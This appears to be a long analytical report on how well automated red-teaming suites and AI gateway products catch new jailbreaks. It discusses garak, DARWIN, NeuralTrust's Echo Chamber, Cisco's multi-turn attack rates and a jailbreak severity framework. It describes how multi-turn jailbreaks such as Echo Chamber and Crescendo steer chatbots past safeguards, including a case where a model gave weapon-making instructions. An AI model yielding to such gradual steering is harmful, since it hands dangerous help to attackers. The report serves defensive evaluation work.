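Erez and colleagues tested only garak, so their results don't show whether another suite would find the same weaknesses. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared four open-source scanners, including garak and PyRIT. It reported that garak scored responses mainly by matching text at that time, while PyRIT used a language model. Garak has since added more scorers that use models, but when two suites report different success rates, the cause may still be the attacks, the scorers or both.

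It is more useful to compare which attack classes each suite finds, after people have checked that the attacks succeeded. Suppose one suite finds 12 classes that work on the bank's chatbot, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second suite found half of the first suite's 12 classes, so it may find about half of all the classes that work. Its 10 classes would then imply a total of about 20. Together the suites found 16, so about four would remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way.

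The estimate assumes that the suites find weaknesses independently. If their developers borrow from each other, the overlap increases and the estimate is too low. It also leaves out any class of attack that neither suite can produce, such as multi-turn attacks when both suites send only single messages.

### Training a detector on automatic attacks

Automated red teaming could still help against new attacks if a detector learned something general from the attacks that red teaming produced. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DARWIN*. Starting with Qwen3Guard as the detector, they repeatedly generated attacks and trained the detector on them, saving versions of both the attacker and the detector along the way.

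The earliest saved detector did poorly against later attacks. One later version of the attacker got it to label 84% of harmful requests safe, with up to 60 tries per request. These count as successful attacks whether or not a model would then answer the requests. Later detectors resisted the earlier attackers better, so the extra training did not simply replace resistance to old attacks with resistance to new ones.

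In a harder test, the researchers kept some attack families out of the whole process, choosing them by how the attacks work rather than by their wording. The earliest detector let through 54% of these attacks and the final one 26%. A detector trained with a fixed collection of strategies let through 49%, which suggests that the variety of attacks in training matters as well as the amount of training.

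This is some of the better evidence that automatically generated attacks can help a detector recognise unfamiliar ones, but about a quarter still got through. The researchers already knew the held-out families, and Qwen3Guard's original training may have included similar attacks. The improved detector judges only the user's latest message, so the result does not extend to attacks that depend on the whole conversation.

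The final detector wrongly flagged almost none of the ordinary quiz questions but 20% of the harmless requests in one of two sets designed to provoke false alarms.

### A test with a frozen version

None of these studies tests a commercial red-teaming suite on an attack class that became public after the vendor froze the suite's version. Such a test would show directly whether the bank could have found June's attack by running the suite in February.

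The tester would first save the whole suite, including its stored attacks, attacker model, instructions and scorer. If the tester saved only the stored attacks and the vendor replaced the attacker model in September, the new model might have been trained on descriptions of June's attack. The test would then measure the model's recall of that attack instead of the suite's ability to find new ones.

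The tester would also save a copy of the target chatbot. When researchers publish a new class of attack, the tester would run the published version against that copy. If the attack fails, the suite had no weakness of that kind to find. If the attack works, the tester would run the frozen suite with a fixed number of attempts, without giving it any information about the new class.

Specialists would then read the successful conversations, and a sample of the apparent failures, to decide whether any worked the same way as the published attack. They should not know which suite produced each conversation. They should write down what counts as the same class of attack before they start, because almost any multi-turn attack would match a broad enough definition.

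Testing on one new attack class would not be enough to estimate how often a suite finds new classes. Even with a random sample of ten, a suite that missed them all could still have as high as about a 26% chance of finding a new class. If it found three of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 7% to 65%.

A suite may pass because it discovered the attack by itself, or because its vendor learned of the attack privately and added it before the version was final. The bank benefits from getting the warning in February either way. But only the first case shows that the suite can find new classes of attack automatically, so the tester should check whether the saved library already contained the attack.

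Researchers could run this test retrospectively on open-source tools. They could install an old version of garak or PyRIT, pair it with an attacker model from the same period, and check whether it finds attacks that appeared later. Commercial suites usually run on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can't install an old version, so the vendor or an independent laboratory with access would have to keep one.

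The bank can do a simpler version itself by keeping the full conversations from its February test and a copy of the chatbot. When June's attack becomes public, its engineers can search those conversations for anything that works the same way, including attacks that the scorer marked as failures. If they find none, they can run the published attack on the saved copy to check whether February's test missed a real weakness.

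## Vendors' case reports of new multi-turn attacks

Some vendors find new attacks and announce them together with an update to their products. These reports resemble the bank's situation in June more closely than benchmarks do, because each describes a specific attack that surprised at least one company. But the company reporting the attack also sells the remedy and chooses which results to release.

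### The discovery of Echo Chamber

NeuralTrust sells a gateway, TrustGate, and a red-teaming product, TrustTest. In June 2025 it announced Echo Chamber, a multi-turn jailbreak that relies on context built up in the conversation. According to NeuralTrust (2025), engineers led by Ahmad Alobaid found the attack during routine tests of its security platform. The company says that it has since added Echo Chamber to both products and that they contain "tens of thousands" of attacks from its research.

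The engineers found the attack before it was added to TrustTest. NeuralTrust does not claim that TrustTest generated it or that TrustGate blocked it when the engineers first tried it. A customer who ran TrustTest in February 2025 would therefore probably not have tested for Echo Chamber. The case is reasonable evidence that a company can find new attacks by testing its own platform, but it is not evidence that either product can handle a new attack before an update.

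NeuralTrust calls Echo Chamber "a new class of threat that goes beyond traditional prompt injection", but multi-turn jailbreaks were already public. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a 2024 technique from Microsoft research that steers a model towards restricted content through a series of harmless-looking questions. Echo Chamber was a new member of a known class if all multi-turn jailbreaks are grouped together, but NeuralTrust has a better case for calling it a new class if context poisoning is separate, as Mishra and colleagues treat it.

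For a customer, it matters more whether a detector trained on Crescendo would also have caught Echo Chamber. NeuralTrust reports no such test.

### Two versions of the success rate

In its announcement, NeuralTrust reports a success rate above 90% for categories "such as violence, hate speech, and illegal instructions". A list further down gives over 90% for "categories like hate speech and violence", with no mention of illegal instructions, and over 40% "across all benchmarked categories".

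The 40% could be an average or the lowest result in any category. If it is the lowest, the rate for illegal instructions could be anywhere from just over 40% to more than 90%. That range would matter to the bank because help with card fraud would probably count as illegal instructions.

NeuralTrust doesn't give the number of attempts either. A 90% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to almost 100% if it comes from ten attempts, but 88% to 92% if it comes from 1,000. The company also doesn't say who or what judged the responses, or how many tries each harmful goal got.

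Most of the successful jailbreaks took one to three turns. Some of them may have been single-message attacks rather than multi-turn ones, unless NeuralTrust leaves the opening messages out of its count.

The rates are for language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. In one demonstration, a model refused a direct request for weapon-making instructions, then provided them after a two-turn attack whose initial prompts contained no unsafe language. NeuralTrust concludes that the attack gets past filters that check each prompt in isolation. This is plausible, since most of the prepared multi-turn attacks passed the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested. But NeuralTrust gives no results for a gateway or a separate filter, including its own.

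### Evidence for the product claim

NeuralTrust says its customers can simulate "this class of multi-turn jailbreaks", and detect and stop such attacks before they reach a live system. The simulation claim is the easiest to believe, because once the company's engineers had added Echo Chamber to TrustTest, customers could run at least the versions they knew about.

TrustGate is the product meant to detect and neutralise attacks on a live chatbot. To support that part of the claim, NeuralTrust would need to publish a detection rate that counts only alarms raised in time to stop the harmful reply. It would also need to publish the false-positive rate at the same setting, measured on whole harmless conversations. Customers often refer back to something a chatbot told them earlier, such as how long a refund takes, and a detector that reacts to any reliance on earlier context could flag many of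 these exchanges. The harmless conversations should therefore include plenty of them.

The phrase "this class" also covers more than the examples NeuralTrust collected. A test should therefore include variants on other subjects, in other languages and at different lengths, written by someone who has not seen those examples. If TrustGate flagged all 60 variants in a random sample, the 3/*n* bound would put its miss rate on such variants at no more than about 5%. Testing TrustGate only on attacks from TrustTest could be circular, because the two products may share a collection of attacks.

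An outside tester could run the same conversations through the versions of TrustGate from before and after the update. If the old version caught 70% of the variants and the new one 95%, the update would have helped. But the 70% would be more useful to a buyer worried about the next new attack, because the old version had not been updated for Echo Chamber.

Anthropic has published attack success rates with and without a defence, though for its own model rather than a gateway. Kumari reports that Anthropic's classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Anthropic was testing its own defence, but the comparison shows how much difference the defence made.

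NeuralTrust's co-founder Alejandro Domingo says the company is developing "context-aware auditing and semantic drift detection". He doesn't say whether TrustGate already had these features when the company made its claim. Semantic drift usually means movement away from a conversation's original subject. Mishra and colleagues also tracked this signal, and their results depended heavily on how the detector combined it with other signals, so the detector's design matters more than the name of the method.

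### How long customers are exposed

The best argument for buying from a company like NeuralTrust is that one discovery can quickly protect every customer. A bank is unlikely to employ people to look for new jailbreaks full-time, but a vendor can spread the cost of that work over its customers. If the vendor's engineers find an attack first, it can update the gateway before criminals use the attack.

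A good way to judge this benefit is to measure the exposure window, the time from an attack's first use to its reliable detection. "Reliable" needs a definition, such as catching 95% of variants written by outsiders at a false-positive rate the customer can accept. Even then, a customer remains exposed until its gateway runs the new detector and blocks what it flags.

Suppose a few people start trying June's attack on the bank's chatbot on 3 June, making two attempts a day between them. On 1 July a vendor publishes the attack, and copycats raise the total to 40 attempts a day. Reliable detection starts on 20 July. The exposure window is 47 days, with 56 attempts before publication and 760 afterwards.

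If the vendor also releases a first update on 1 July that catches 80% of attempts from then on, it stops 608 of the 816 attempts made during the window, or about three-quarters. The window, as defined here, stays the same length. Quick, imperfect updates can therefore be very valuable, especially when publication leads many people to copy the attack.

This vendor could also advertise a response time of zero days, because it released the update on the day it published the attack. That figure would leave out the four weeks when people were already using the attack and the 19 days when the detector missed a fifth of attempts.

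The start of an exposure window is hard to establish because attackers don't announce when they first use a jailbreak. The earliest case in a company's logs shows only the latest date the window could have started, and finding that case requires logs of whole conversations.

The other dates are easier to publish. Google's release notes for Model Armor, for example, already date its filter versions. To turn those dates into exposure windows, Google would also have to publish when each attack first appeared and how well each version detected it.

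NeuralTrust's announcement doesn't say when its engineers found the attack or when customers received the updates, so the time between the two can't be calculated. The announcement is dated 26 June 2025 but describes press coverage "since its unveiling", so either the attack was already public or NeuralTrust edited the page later. Either way, the company's statement that it has "already" added the attack to its products doesn't show that customers got the update before the attack became public.

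Publication also affects people who use other gateways. NeuralTrust says coverage of Echo Chamber appeared in outlets with more than 21 million readers a month. That publicity may have prompted other vendors to update their detectors, but it also exposed the technique to potential attackers while some detectors were presumably still out of date.

Researchers who report attacks to model developers may not know how long the models will stay exposed either. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave draws on his experience leading FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He says that developers listen to reports but dispute how serious the problems are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

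### Cisco's tests of chatbots

In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering conversations towards biological weapons. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* summarises the investigation but gives no success rates.

The headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) also includes the claim that success rates "hit 88%". This figure probably comes from a different Cisco test, published in May, where the highest multi-turn success rate was 88.30%. That rate was for a version of xAI's Grok, which is not one of the three chatbots in the July story.

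The May test is more informative because Conley and Chang (2026) explain in *Proprietary Problems* how they counted. They sent 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks to 15 closed models from five developers. This table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on six of the models. The single-turn figure for Nova 2 Lite is calculated from the difference Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
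|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-turn attacks far better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but Nova 2 Lite resisted multi-turn attacks better. A buyer should therefore test a model with both kinds of attack, and test it again after changing a setting, since turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks.

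The difference between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of spreading an attack over several messages. Cisco used separate sets of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and deliberately included many prompts likely to work. One set may have been harder for some models to resist than the other.

The multi-turn rates also count attacks rather than conversations. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 4.8 per conversation. If the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were independent, an 11.16% success rate would mean at least one success in about 43% of conversations of average length. Attacks within a conversation are probably related, so the real share may be lower.

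Conley and Chang grouped the multi-turn attacks into five families. Success rates across all the models ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. Within each attack family, rates varied far more between models, by about 80 to 89 percentage points, so an average across models is a poor guide to how the bank's model would respond to a particular strategy. Crescendo and role-play, at least, were already well known, so the test provides little evidence about new classes of attack.

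It also does not show how well gateways work, because Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts, content filters or other software that a company might add. Cisco sells AI Defense, which is meant to protect such models, so it has an interest in showing that they need protection. Cisco could provide direct evidence of how well AI Defense works by running the same attacks on the same models behind it, along with enough harmless conversations to measure false positives.

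Chang told the *Journal* that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. FAR.AI's results show that the persistence needed can differ greatly between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks, run against four frontier models, produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest but none for the two strongest. More effort might have produced a jailbreak for the strongest two, so this doesn't refute Chang, but a bank would reasonably prefer one of them.

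More recent figures from Gray Swan support the same conclusion. Its tests of safeguards against biological misuse include both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and it reports a 6.2% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt. These, too, are tests of models rather than gateways. A similar comparison of gateways, with the same new attacks and the same model behind each one, would be much more useful to someone choosing a filter.

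### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

How dangerous a jailbreak is depends on the harm it enables as well as its success rate. An attack that always gets a chatbot to swear may matter less than one that occasionally helps somebody break into a computer network. NeuralTrust called Echo Chamber "critical" in its headline, but didn't use a published scale that would let readers compare the attack with others.

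In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Capabilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
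| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores fall into two categories, severity and likelihood, and combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use would not get a high rating if it gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

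The baseline for capability gain changes as models and tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score 2 this year and 0 in 2028. A rating should therefore always include a date. The Forum still expects companies to handle attacks that score 0 through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

Anthropic had already released an early draft of its own severity framework, which Tom's Hardware dates to July 2026 and describes as strikingly similar. Anthropic published it with a detailed list of the cyber harms that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model are and are not designed to prevent. Gateway vendors could usefully publish the same kind of list for attack classes.

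If vendors used the Forum's scores, they would have to separate how powerful an attack is from how much publicity it gets. NeuralTrust's published results for Echo Chamber concern hate speech, violence and illegal instructions, so they provide little basis for a cyber rating. To support one, NeuralTrust would have to show what Echo Chamber lets someone do in a cyberattack that other tools don't.

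The ease-of-discovery score would also show the harm of publishing an attack. An attack that took a specialist team weeks to find might score 0 or 1 while it was private and 3 once anyone could look it up. A vendor that found a severe attack would then have a clear reason to tell other vendors before telling the public.

A common scale might also reduce the disputes that Gleave describes, although the Forum's founders build the models that researchers would be reporting on. The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 before then.

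The framework wouldn't cover many of the bank's problems. For example, a jailbreak that gets the bank's chatbot to give investment advice would break the bank's rules without helping anyone carry out a cyberattack. The four scores also don't measure how easily a filter can detect a jailbreak, so the bank's gateway could block one attack and miss another with the same critical rating.
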